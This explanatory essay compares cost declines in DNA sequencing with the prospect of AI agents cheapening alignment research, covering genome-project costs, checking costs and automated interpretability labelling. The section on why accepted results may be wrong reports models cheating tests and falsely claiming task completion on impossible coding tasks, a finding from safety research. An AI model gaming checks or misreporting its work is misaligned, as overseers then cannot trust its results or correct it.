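# Can AI tools make alignment research steadily cheaper, as new machines did for DNA sequencing?

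## The question and the terms it needs

Some ambitious projects succeed partly because their tools get cheaper while the work is going on. The Human Genome Project, the international effort that began in 1990 to read human DNA, had a fixed goal and a tool whose price kept dropping. Science News' *How machines help us decipher our genes* describes a 1990s visit to one of the project's centres, where rows of automated sequencing machines filled a large room. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. People have done most of that work by hand, but AI systems can now carry out some of the research themselves. The question is whether alignment research will get the kind of help that sequencing got if those systems keep getting better and cheaper.

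Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, set out a version of this hope in March 2022 in *alignment mvp*. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is a first version of a product that is just good enough to use.) He planned to build an AI system that could help solve the rest of the alignment problem. The plan didn't require people to have fundamentally new ideas, but they had to be able to recognise a good proposal, possibly with help from an AI they trusted. By August 2026 the AI company Anthropic was arguing for automation on grounds of speed. Its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that safety research should be automated because it has to keep pace with AI that is beginning to build itself. Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that it is "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research, which is the same kind of judgement that Leike's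 plan relied on.

### Who has compared alignment with the genome project

The Human Genome Project comes up in discussions of AI, though usually for reasons other than cost. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Roelof Botha told Eric Ho that Ho's work sounded like a parallel to the project. Ho runs Goodfire, which studies the insides of neural networks, and he replied that his team thinks about the analogy a lot. Botha's parallel was that biologists learned to read DNA and then to edit it, and Goodfire wants to do both to a neural network.

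Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, presents the project as a model for governing AI, with public money, international rules for sharing data and part of the budget set aside for ethics. She grants that AI has no "neat endpoint" at which the project would be complete. Writers who ask how hard alignment is have used other comparisons. *how hard a problem is alignment my opinionated answer* compares it to P vs NP, a famous unsolved problem in theoretical computer science.

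Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the costs of alignment research and DNA sequencing, so the answer has to come from the records of particular pieces of work.

### The work and the tools

"Alignment research" covers jobs that differ a good deal in how easily a machine could do them. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, which designs and runs experiments, conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical research is the most obvious fit for the abilities AI is acquiring now, and that conceptual research is trickier because it gives no verifiable signal of progress. He counts the design of benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) as conceptual, even though it is often the hardest part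 of an empirical project. An agent that raises a benchmark score has therefore done only the empirical part of the project, after someone else decided that the score was worth raising.

One branch of alignment research studies the insides of AI systems. Developers specify how a neural network learns and then find out afterwards what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond watching their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that studies the network's internal mechanisms. It looks like a natural candidate for cheaper tools, since a large network has far more parts than people could inspect one at a time.

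The tool is the AI research agent, a language model with software tools that proposes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps. Definitions vary, and Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a process that people designed from automating research itself, including the ideas. An AI that follows a recipe to write a label for each of ten thousand network parts is automating a process. It would be automating research if it decided that labels were the wrong approach and tried something else. As of October 2026, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents can attempt long AI research projects from end to end, but the best results still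 come from agents working with human researchers, who matter most in finding ideas.

The comparison with sequencing needs three more terms. Unit cost is the cost of one countable piece of output, such as reading one base (chemical "letter") of DNA or testing one training method. An improving-tool tailwind is a fall in unit cost because the project's tools get better while it runs. An endpoint is a stated condition that outsiders can check and that, once met, means the project counts as finished.

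### Cheaper attempts, cheaper results, and results known to be right

Suppose an AI company announces that its agents have made alignment research a hundred times cheaper. The company could mean that attempts are cheaper, because an agent can propose a training method and test it for a few dollars. It could mean that results are cheaper, where a result is an attempt that has passed whatever check the company uses. Or it could mean that it now costs less to get a result that is correct and that people have good reason to believe. People often confuse these three claims, and the evidence so far is much better for cheaper attempts than for the other two.

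Jiaqi Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that science as a whole has this problem. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, and that effort worked as a rough filter against bad papers. AI has removed much of the work of writing papers but has not reduced the work of checking them by as much. Validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim, usually takes the most work to check, because each new reader has to rebuild the argument from the prose. Ma cites tests in which automated checkers catch far too few of the significant errors in manuscripts to serve as a filter.

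Ding and colleagues found a similar gap when they examined 24 systems that do research automatically, most of them in computing and AI. Code was available for 83% of them. Only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. (Two people coding the same systems agreed better about what each team had released than about subtler matters such as novelty, so these are among the survey's firmer figures.)

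Checking can also slow research down when no human reads anything. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) concerns agents that design data systems such as key-value stores. To evaluate a design, the agent has to run it under many combinations of workload and failure, so one round of designing and testing can take hours and a whole campaign can take weeks. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which describes an AI system for inventing algorithms, reports that verification "remains the central bottleneck". The system's panel of AI reviewers caught many bugs and reduced overclaiming but did not guarantee correctness.

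### What one accepted result costs

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. It is an original illustration with invented figures, and it comes from no published source.

Let a candidate result cost *c* to produce and *v* to check, and let a share *p* of candidates pass the check. On average it takes 1/*p* candidates to get one that passes, and each of them costs *c* + *v* whether it passes or not. So one accepted result costs:

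(*c* + *v*) / *p*

If *c* = $1,000, *v* = $200 and *p* = 0.5, an accepted result costs $1,200 / 0.5 = $2,400. If AI then cuts the cost of producing a candidate a hundredfold, to $10, an accepted result costs $210 / 0.5 = $420. This is a large saving, but the cost has fallen by a factor of almost six, not a hundred. Further cuts in *c* would save very little, because an accepted result would still cost *v* / *p* = $400 even if candidates were free.

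The calculation assumes that *p*, the share of attempts that pass, stays constant, but Ma's point about filters suggests that it might change. People are more selective about what they try when an attempt costs $1,000 than when it costs $10. If *p* fell from a half to a tenth, an accepted result would cost $210 / 0.1 = $2,100, and nearly all of the saving would be gone.

An accepted result may still be wrong, too. Suppose that one in five of the results that pass the $200 check is mistaken, and that a stricter check, costing $400, would catch every mistake and reject nothing sound. The stricter check passes 40% of candidates. Here is what the hundredfold cut in *c* does to each of the three things the company might have meant:

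| What the money buys | Before | After | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $1,000 | $10 | 100 |
| One result that passes the ordinary check | $2,400 | $420 | 5.7 |
| One result that passes the strict check | $3,500 | $1,025 | 3.4 |

The model is crude. It treats failed experiments as pure waste, although they teach researchers something, and it assumes a flat price per check, although a benchmark may cost a lot to build and very little to run again. The low cost of rerunning a benchmark is a reason for optimism, because where a good automatic test already exists, *v* is small and nearly all of the fall in *c* carries through to the cost of a result. The best example comes from mathematics. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof, can reject a bad proof without human judgement. The choice of problem therefore matters a great deal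 in experiments with research agents. Anthropic explains in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are less neat. It adds that if agents can generate ideas in bulk, the bottleneck could move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

People can also try to lower *v* directly. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of its claims, evidence and assumptions that readers can check piece by piece. This would raise *c* a little to lower *v* for later readers.

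### Why an accepted result may be wrong

In alignment, the strict check in the table may not exist. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, give reasons to worry about this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree about it, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, just as people can recognise a bus without being able to define one precisely. Others, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, are ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what a set of laboratory tests implies about a powerful AI system's behaviour in the world is one of these, since nobody can safely put the system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens.

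Agents can also pass a check by reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how people measure it, without doing what they wanted. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are not everyday rates, because impossible tasks encourage cheating, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They worry about what happens later, because training an agent on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The pass rate *p* would then rise and accepted results would get cheaper, but the share of them that are true might not improve.

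One defence is a held-out test, one that the researcher, human or AI, could not see or optimise against. It works well for scores but less well for judgements.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He proposes starting with research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. He thinks agents could do a huge amount of it, and that some of what they learn would help people automate the conceptual work safely. He and Bowkis and colleagues agree that some alignment research is easy to check and some is very hard. They disagree about how far success with the easy part carries over to the hard part, which we can't settle by arithmetic.

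### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to sequencing and to each attempt at automating alignment research:

1. **What is one unit of output?** An hour of an agent's time is something a laboratory buys. A tested training method is something it gets. And without an endpoint, nobody can say how many units the project needs.
2. **What does a unit cost?** A full answer includes the failed attempts and the checking, which published prices often leave out.
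3. **Who checks it?** It could be a person, a fixed test or another AI, and it makes a difference whether the agent could see the test while it worked.
4. **What happens as the tool improves?** The cost of an attempt should fall, but the cost of checking and the share of wrong results could go either way. In alignment there is a further complication, because a better research agent is also a more capable AI system, and the amount of safety work to be done may grow along with it.

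## The Human Genome Project and the cost of sequencing

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, sequencing the whole human genome would have cost more than the project's entire budget. The planners expected sequencing to get cheaper and spent part of the money on developing cheaper methods. Sequencing did get much cheaper, and the project finished early and under budget. But the most famous drop in cost came too late to help the project.

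### How the project read a genome

One copy of the human genome is about 3 billion bases long, and no machine could read it from end to end. The project therefore began with mapping, which means finding landmarks along each chromosome and working out their order and spacing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran a large part of the American effort, compares these maps to scaffolds that held the pieces of sequence in place.

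Laboratories then broke the DNA into fragments and used chemical reactions to work out the order of the bases in each one. The string of bases from one fragment is called a read. Reads in the project were usually about 500 bases long, according to Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Computers joined the reads into longer stretches by finding where they overlapped, a step known as assembly. To get enough overlaps, laboratories read each part of the genome several times. The average number of times is called the coverage.

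The last step, finishing, took a lot of skilled labour to close gaps and sort out doubtful stretches. NHGRI distinguishes a draft, which covered about 90% of the genome with about one error in 1,000 bases, from a finished sequence, which covered over 95% with about one error in 10,000. The sequence that the project released in 2003 was better than the finished standard required, with an estimated error rate below one in 100,000.

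### What the first genome cost

Figures for the cost of the first genome vary widely, mostly because they include different work. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide. Laboratories produced it in 15 months, from April 1999 to June 2000. Turning the draft into a finished sequence took until 2003 and cost about $150 million more, a third of the combined total. Including mapping and earlier sequencing brings the cost of the first genome to between $500 million and $1 billion.

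The whole US programme cost about $2.7 billion, which covered mapping, new technology, the genomes of other organisms, research on ethics, and management, as well as human sequencing. The draft and the finishing would have made up only a sixth of the total even if the United States had paid for all of that work, which it didn't. Cheaper sequencing could save money only on that part.

As the project ended, NHGRI estimated that a second reference genome would cost about $50 million with the methods of 2003. Better machines and experience each explain some of the difference from $450 million. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that NHGRI's staff expected a second attempt to cost less simply because the laboratories had done it before.

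### The price target in the 1990 plan

The project's first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), estimated the cost of sequencing at $2 to $5 per finished base. At that price, 3 billion bases would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. The two US agencies that wrote the plan, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), expected to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion, on the whole project.

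Sequencing was also too slow. In the most advanced laboratories, one person with one machine could finish about 2,000 bases a day. At that rate, the genome would have taken more than 4,000 years.

The plan's target was 50 cents per base, which would bring the total cost down to $1.5 billion, half the budget. Until sequencing reached that price, the agencies would not consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome. In the meantime they would pay for maps, pilot projects on stretches of 200,000 to 1 million bases, and work on simpler organisms such as yeast. Scientists could use all of this whether or not the price fell.

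This order of work matters for the comparison with other fields because a falling price helps most when a project can put off its most expensive stage. The genome project could do this, and it produced its draft of the human genome in its ninth and tenth years.

The agencies also funded work to bring the price down. Mark Guyer, Kris Wetterstrand and Jane Peterson, who worked on the project at NIH, recall in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that a 1988 National Research Council report shaped the project's approach. It recommended funding work that might improve the scale or efficiency of mapping and sequencing by five to ten times at a step. In its first few years NIH supported 18 research centres, which developed three sequencing technologies as part of their work. Six later grants of $1 million to $6.7 million a year were meant to speed up automated sequencing, as Oncology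 NEWS International reported at the time in *New Awards for DNA Sequencing*.

NIH and DOE were unsure whether improving existing methods would be enough, so they also paid for research on entirely new ones. Improvements were enough for the project itself, which finished with a heavily automated form of Sanger sequencing, a chemical method older than the project.

The final cost goal was under 25 cents per finished base. DOE's *Research Goals* records that by November 2002 laboratories were working at under 9 cents, a 22- to 56-fold drop from the $2 to $5 of 1990. Guyer and his colleagues put the reduction at "at least five orders of magnitude", but that would require a starting price of at least $9,000 a base, and nothing in the 1990 plan suggests a price that high.

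### Was the fall steady?

During the project it more or less was. At a workshop in July 2002, which NHGRI's *Sequencing and Re-Sequencing the Biome!* (2002) summarises, scientists noted that costs had followed a straight line since 1990, starting from about $10 per base. (That is a higher starting point than the plan's, which shows how loose the early figures are.)

Cost records are much better from 2001 on, because NHGRI began collecting costs from the sequencing centres it funded. The best-known chart of this data shows the cost per genome. NHGRI calculates it by multiplying the cost of reading a million bases (a megabase) by the 3,000 megabases in a genome, and then by the coverage that the machines of the time needed.

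The halving time is a simple way to test whether a fall is steady. Divide the number of months by the number of times the cost halved, which is log₂(starting cost / final cost). Between September 2001 and October 2007, for instance, the cost fell by a factor of 13.3. That is 3.74 halvings in 73 months, or one every 20 months. The same calculation for the rest of the series gives:

| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost per genome at the end | Halving time |
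|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2015 | $7.1 million | $1,245 | 8 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 63 months |

The halving times are original calculations. The costs come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio, except for the last one, which comes from DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. (The later rows of Wetterstrand and LoTempio's cost-per-genome table are out of step with their own figures for the cost per megabase.)

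The cost of sequencing did not fall steadily. It halved about every 14 months on average over the whole series, but none of the three periods had a halving time close to that. The middle period was uneven as well. The cost halved about every five months until October 2011, and then took three and a half years to fall from $7,743 to $4,211. During 2014 it rose by 43% in nine months. Then, between April and July 2015, it dropped by two-thirds. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute that drop to a new Illumina system, which used largely the same chemistry as before but ran many instruments in parallel.

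The steepest part of the cost curve began in January 2008, when the centres' figures switched from Sanger sequencing to "second-generation" machines, which read enormous numbers of short fragments at once. In the year to October 2008 the cost per genome fell by a factor of about 21. The Human Genome Project had ended in April 2003, nearly five years before the switch, so it benefited only from the slower decline of the 1990s and early 2000s. The steep fall therefore can't explain why the project came in under budget.

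Public money also contributed to the fall in cost. In 2004 NHGRI made the first grants in a new technology programme, with a five-year goal of cutting the cost of a genome to $100,000. The cost series fell below that mark in October 2009, at $70,333. In *More than Moore's Mores* (2018), the historian Joseph November warns against treating such curves as laws of nature. He discusses Moore's law, the observation that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. It held for decades partly because the semiconductor industry drew up roadmaps with targets and deadlines for its engineers. The fall in genome costs also depended on people who set targets and funded attempts to reach them, some of which failed.

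The 2008 switch also shows how a unit cost can mislead. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a megabase fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26, but the cost of a genome fell by a factor of only 5. The new machines produced much shorter reads, which are harder to fit together, so NHGRI raised the coverage in its calculation from 6 to 30, which meant sequencing five times as many bases for each genome.

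### What the curve leaves out

The series covers what NHGRI calls production. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, utilities, administration, overheads, initial data processing, and the cost of the machines spread over three years. This is a fairly full account of what it takes to run a sequencing line. It excludes:

- quality control for sequencing projects
- the development of better sequencing technology and software
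- the management of individual projects
- computing equipment
- assembly, comparison with other genomes, and interpretation of the results.

NHGRI's curve mainly tracks *c*, the cost of production in the last section's formula. It excludes the money spent on making *c* fall and much of *v*, the cost of checking.

Together, those exclusions make a large difference. In October 2005 the series put the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at $13.8 million. The dog genome, which is about that size and was published the same year, cost around $30 million to sequence over the life of the project, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio. Some of the gap arises because the dog project began years earlier, when prices were higher, but those earlier prices are still part of what the genome cost.

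The accounting also changed. Until 2004 the centres reported "fully loaded" costs, which included some development of technology and software, and then they moved to a narrower "production only" figure. Part of the fall in cost around that time may therefore come from the change in definition. NHGRI's own figures for 2004 also differ. Its account of the technology programme gives the cost of a draft genome as about $10 million, while the series gives $18 million to $29 million.

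The costs of the first genome and a recent one are also hard to compare because the products are different. The first was a finished sequence that scientists assembled without a reference. Since 2008, the figures in the series have been based on the assumption that a reference genome already exists, which the first genome made possible. A laboratory can align its short reads to that reference and look for differences, which is easier than assembling them from scratch. Without a reference, it would need more coverage, which would cost more.

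Interpretation is the largest omission if the aim is to improve medicine. November describes a small 2014 study in which Stanford doctors tried using whole-genome sequencing with patients. Each patient had a huge number of unique variations, and there were no good tools for interpreting them. Sequencing had become thousands of times cheaper by then, but it did little for those patients.

### What a genome costs now

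NHGRI's series of measured sequencing costs ends in May 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), which republishes the figures, had no later data as of August 2026. Any newer estimate has to start from the prices companies advertise.

Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* claims that a machine the company released in 2023 could sequence a genome at 30-fold coverage for under $100 if the customer wanted tens of thousands of genomes a year. The same page attributes a $200 genome to Illumina and, in 2024, a $100 genome to Ultima Genomics. Complete Genomics sells sequencing machines and presents itself as the winner of the race, so its account needs some caution.

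The newer $100 figure and NHGRI's $525 may not include the same costs. A 2010 blog post, *The cost of doing sequencing*, points out that the "$10,000 genome" people spoke of covered only consumables, such as chemicals and the glass slides on which the reactions happen, and left out the machine, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the newer claims also count only consumables, part of the difference between $525 and $100 is labour, equipment and overheads that the laboratory still has to pay for. The price of a genome has probably kept falling since 2022, but these figures don't show by how much.

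### A finish line that people had to choose

In 1990 the aim was to eventually sequence all 3.2 billion letters of the genome, according to NHGRI's history of the project. By 1998 the planners had split the work into two steps. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights* lists a working draft of 90% of the genome by 2001 and a "complete, high-quality" sequence by 2003.

The project declared itself complete in April 2003 based on the *gene-containing part* of the genome. According to DOE, the goal was to finish 95% of that part to 99.99% accuracy, and the project reported 99%. But the sequence still had 341 gaps, and it contained 2.85 billion bases, about 89% of a genome of 3.2 billion. World Anvil's *Human Genome Project*, a popular summary, puts the share at about 92% and dates the final gapless version to January 2022, almost 19 years later.

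The project met its standard of sequencing 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, but it would have fallen short of 95% of the whole genome. The missing regions were mostly long repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not read reliably, and it made sense to stop and let biologists use the rest. But the standard was a convention, and the people who set it took account of what their tools could do.

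The convention was still very useful because it set a threshold for a specific quantity, and laboratories outside the project could check whether a given stretch of sequence met it. Planners could also use it to work out how many bases remained and what they would cost to sequence. Alignment research has no such agreed standard.

### Why cheaper sequencing helped so much

Some tools get cheaper without making a project much easier. Several features of DNA sequencing made the savings count.

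The units of work were nearly identical. Reading the two-billionth base took the same method as reading the first, with no new idea needed. The project could therefore divide the genome among laboratories in about 18 countries, and any improvement to the machines applied to almost all the remaining work. Only the repetitive regions needed different methods, and they were finished last.

Laboratories also shared a measure of error. For Sanger sequencing, NHGRI counted only bases with a quality score of at least Q20, which means an estimated 1% or lower chance that the base is wrong. A centre therefore could not reduce its reported costs by producing inaccurate sequence. After 2008, each manufacturer had its own quality score, and the centres had to judge whether it was equivalent to the old standard. Costs before and after the switch are therefore a little less comparable than the smooth line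 on the chart suggests.

DNA does not change when someone reads it, so a laboratory can check a result by sequencing the same fragment again or sending it to a rival. If each read has a 1% chance of getting a particular base wrong, and the errors are independent, two reads will both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. Real errors are not fully independent, because some stretches of DNA are hard for every machine of a given type, so laboratories used more than two reads. In the Human Genome Project, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, reading each base about six times brought the error rate down to one in 10,000.

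Much of the checking consisted of more sequencing, so whatever made sequencing cheaper also made the checking cheaper. In the last section's invented example, a fixed *v* limited the saving, but in sequencing, part of *v* fell along with *c*.

Finishing did not get cheaper in the same way, because it depended on skilled people. NHGRI estimated that by 2006 a draft genome cost about $14 million and a finished one would have cost $20 million to $25 million. By 2015 laboratories had largely stopped finishing human genomes, because they had a reference genome to compare against and a good draft was enough for most of their purposes.

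## Language models that label the parts of a neural network

The closest match in alignment research to a base of DNA is a label, a short plain-English description of what one part of a neural network responds to. Language models can write millions of these labels, and several groups have published their cost per label. In one 2024 comparison, a new method and a cheaper model together cut the cost about 150-fold. It is harder to judge how useful a label is, and some leading researchers now doubt that the labels describe the right parts.

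### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron.

Most neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to label individually. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activity (a particular combination of neurons) that they take to represent one concept.

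To find features, they train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list that is nearly all zeros, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the standard form:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the layer's activations, z is the long list and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training sets W and b so that ĥ is close to h while few entries of z are active. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction.

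This training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out what each one means. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with SAEs that had up to 262,000 features for a single layer, far too many for people to label by hand.

### How a language model writes and tests a label

A team at OpenAI that included Jan Leike introduced the basic loop in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The version that Paulo and colleagues built for SAE features has three steps:

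1. **Collect.** They run the network on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. **Explain.** They show a language model 40 excerpts in which the feature is active, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. The model writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common. One feature, for example, got a label about adjectives for a person's expertise, such as "skilled" and "qualified".
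3. **Score.** They give the description to a language model along with other excerpts, and the model has to work out from the description where the feature is active.

The first step misses some features. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no examples to base their labels on.

### What a label cost in 2024

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated what it would cost to label 1.5 million features of GPT-2. The cost per feature is a simple division:

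| Method | Cost of 1.5 million labels | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents |
| New method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.57 cents |
| New method with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.087 cents |

The cost falls by a factor of about 24 at the first step and 6.5 at the second. On EleutherAI's price list, writing a million labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3,400. Scoring them cost $96,000 with the old test, simulation, and $2,540 with either of two new ones, detection and fuzzing. Cheaper scoring therefore cut the total from $99,400 to $5,940, a factor of 17. The factor is the same with the cheaper model GPT-4o mini. Of the 150-fold fall, a factor of 17 came from cheaper scoring and 6.5 from a cheaper model. The listed prices don't explain the remaining factor of 1.4.

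How much the new scoring tests save depends on which version of simulation they are compared with. Paulo and colleagues found that the tests were about 30 times cheaper than simulation one token at a time, but only about five times cheaper than a version that handles all the tokens at once. The faster version needs probabilities that the sellers of the best closed models don't provide.

Unlike NHGRI's price history, these figures don't track prices over time, so they don't show that labels get cheaper as AI improves. The factor of 6.5 is the saving from choosing Llama 3.1 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both were on sale, and EleutherAI found Llama's labels somewhat worse. The factor of 17 came from people redesigning the test.

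The price was also low because EleutherAI assumed a light check, in which the scorer sees only five excerpts per feature. Paulo and colleagues later priced a check with 100 excerpts, and fuzzing with Llama 70B came to 0.68 cents per feature. At that rate, scoring GPT-2's 1.5 million features would cost about $10,000, nearly eight times EleutherAI's price for writing and scoring together. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a label at only 0.02 cents, which looks low, because the 40 excerpts alone would cost more than twice as much at the price per token they use for scoring. Even after correcting for this, a careful check costs about 15 times as much as the label. In the formula from the first section, *v* is therefore much larger than *c*, and reducing *c* would save almost nothing.

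### Why Transluce's labels cost 50 times more

Transluce, another non-profit laboratory, reported a much higher price three months later. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons of one type in Llama 3.1 8B for 4.6 cents each. They spent $15,951 on writing descriptions and $5,174 on computing time to score them.

That is 53 times EleutherAI's lowest price, but it covers 50 descriptions of each neuron. The neurons in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, often on different kinds of text, so each neuron needed two labels. For each label, the explainer wrote 25 candidates, and the team kept the one with the highest score. Each description therefore cost 0.092 cents, almost the same as EleutherAI's 0.087 cents. The match is partly luck, since the two groups used different models and tests.

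EleutherAI also needs a trained SAE before it has any features to label, whereas Transluce labels neurons, which are already part of the network. EleutherAI's $1,300 covers only the language model that writes and scores the labels, not SAE training.

A member of Choi's team also labelled 100 neurons by hand, one sign each, in six hours, or 3.6 minutes per label. At that speed the full set would take about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work. The person's labels scored 0.55 on average and the automatic ones 0.61. The scoring model had been trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, so the team repeated the test with a model that hadn't, and the automatic labels still scored higher, at 0.38 to 0.34. For this job AI has replaced slow human labour at a tiny fraction of the cost, at least if the scores measure the right thing.

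### What the scores measure

Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label might be too broad ("the word 'stop'") or too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"). The main scoring methods differ in how well they catch such mistakes:

- **Simulation:** a model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. EleutherAI found that broad labels can do well, because the correlation can stay high even if the model predicts activity on every "stop".
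- **Detection:** a model reads whole excerpts and picks out those in which the feature is active. Some of the excerpts don't activate it, so a broad label should lose points.
- **Fuzzing:** someone marks certain tokens in each excerpt, correctly in some and wrongly in others, and a model has to tell which markings are right.
- **Intervention:** researchers change the feature's activity while the network writes text. A model then judges whether the label has become more likely in light of the altered text.

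The first three test what activates a feature, and intervention tests what the feature does to the network's output. Paulo and colleagues found one feature that makes a network produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the text that activates it. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on intervention. *From Input to Output* (2026), which proposes labelling both what activates a feature and what it does, gives the example of a feature that is activated by text about cats and makes the output more affectionate. It argues that neither "cats" nor "cuteness" would be an adequate label.

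The scores agree moderately well with people's judgements. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores, 0.60 with the simulation scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

But a high score may only mean that the test was easy. If the excerpts without the feature come from random text, a vague label is often enough to tell them from the excerpts with it. EleutherAI tried the reverse test, asking a model to write sentences that fit a label, and for many labels none of the sentences activated the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder version of detection that includes excerpts in which a similar feature is active but the labelled one is not. It also has two models from different companies test each other's labels.

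Some problems involve more than one feature, so even the hardest excerpts don't reveal them. An SAE may split one concept among several features, or a feature may seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature is active instead. *DECODE* (2026) points out that each feature looks fine by itself in such cases, so scoring features one at a time misses the fault. Someone who relied on the label to watch for a concept would miss the exceptions.

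### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the learned weights of language models of several sizes with random numbers. They trained SAEs on these scrambled networks and on the originals, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scrambled and original networks scored similarly in many settings, though the gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. Labels could still score poorly, and their scores dropped to near chance when the team fed a trained network random noise instead of text.

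The likely reason is that text already has structure. A scrambled network still responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and a language model can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that such an SAE may be accurately describing the little that a random network does. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features of scrambled networks mostly responded to only one or a few tokens, while features of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract concepts.

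This result shows that a high average score is poor evidence that the labels describe anything the network learned, which is what an alignment researcher wants to know. It doesn't show that labels of trained networks are wrong. Intervention scores may be better evidence. Paulo and colleagues found that these scores clearly distinguished a trained SAE from a random one, but they randomized the SAE, not the network, so their test doesn't directly address Heap and colleagues' result.

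### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

An SAE could also find the wrong features in a trained network, and this is hard to check because nobody knows the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though the reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance in the data. The test shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, though real networks may be easier or harder than the artificial data.

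In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector hadn't seen in training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a network's activations. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment".

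Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using a wider set of tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data. The team had wanted SAEs to do better than simpler methods, but their follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare SAEs with.

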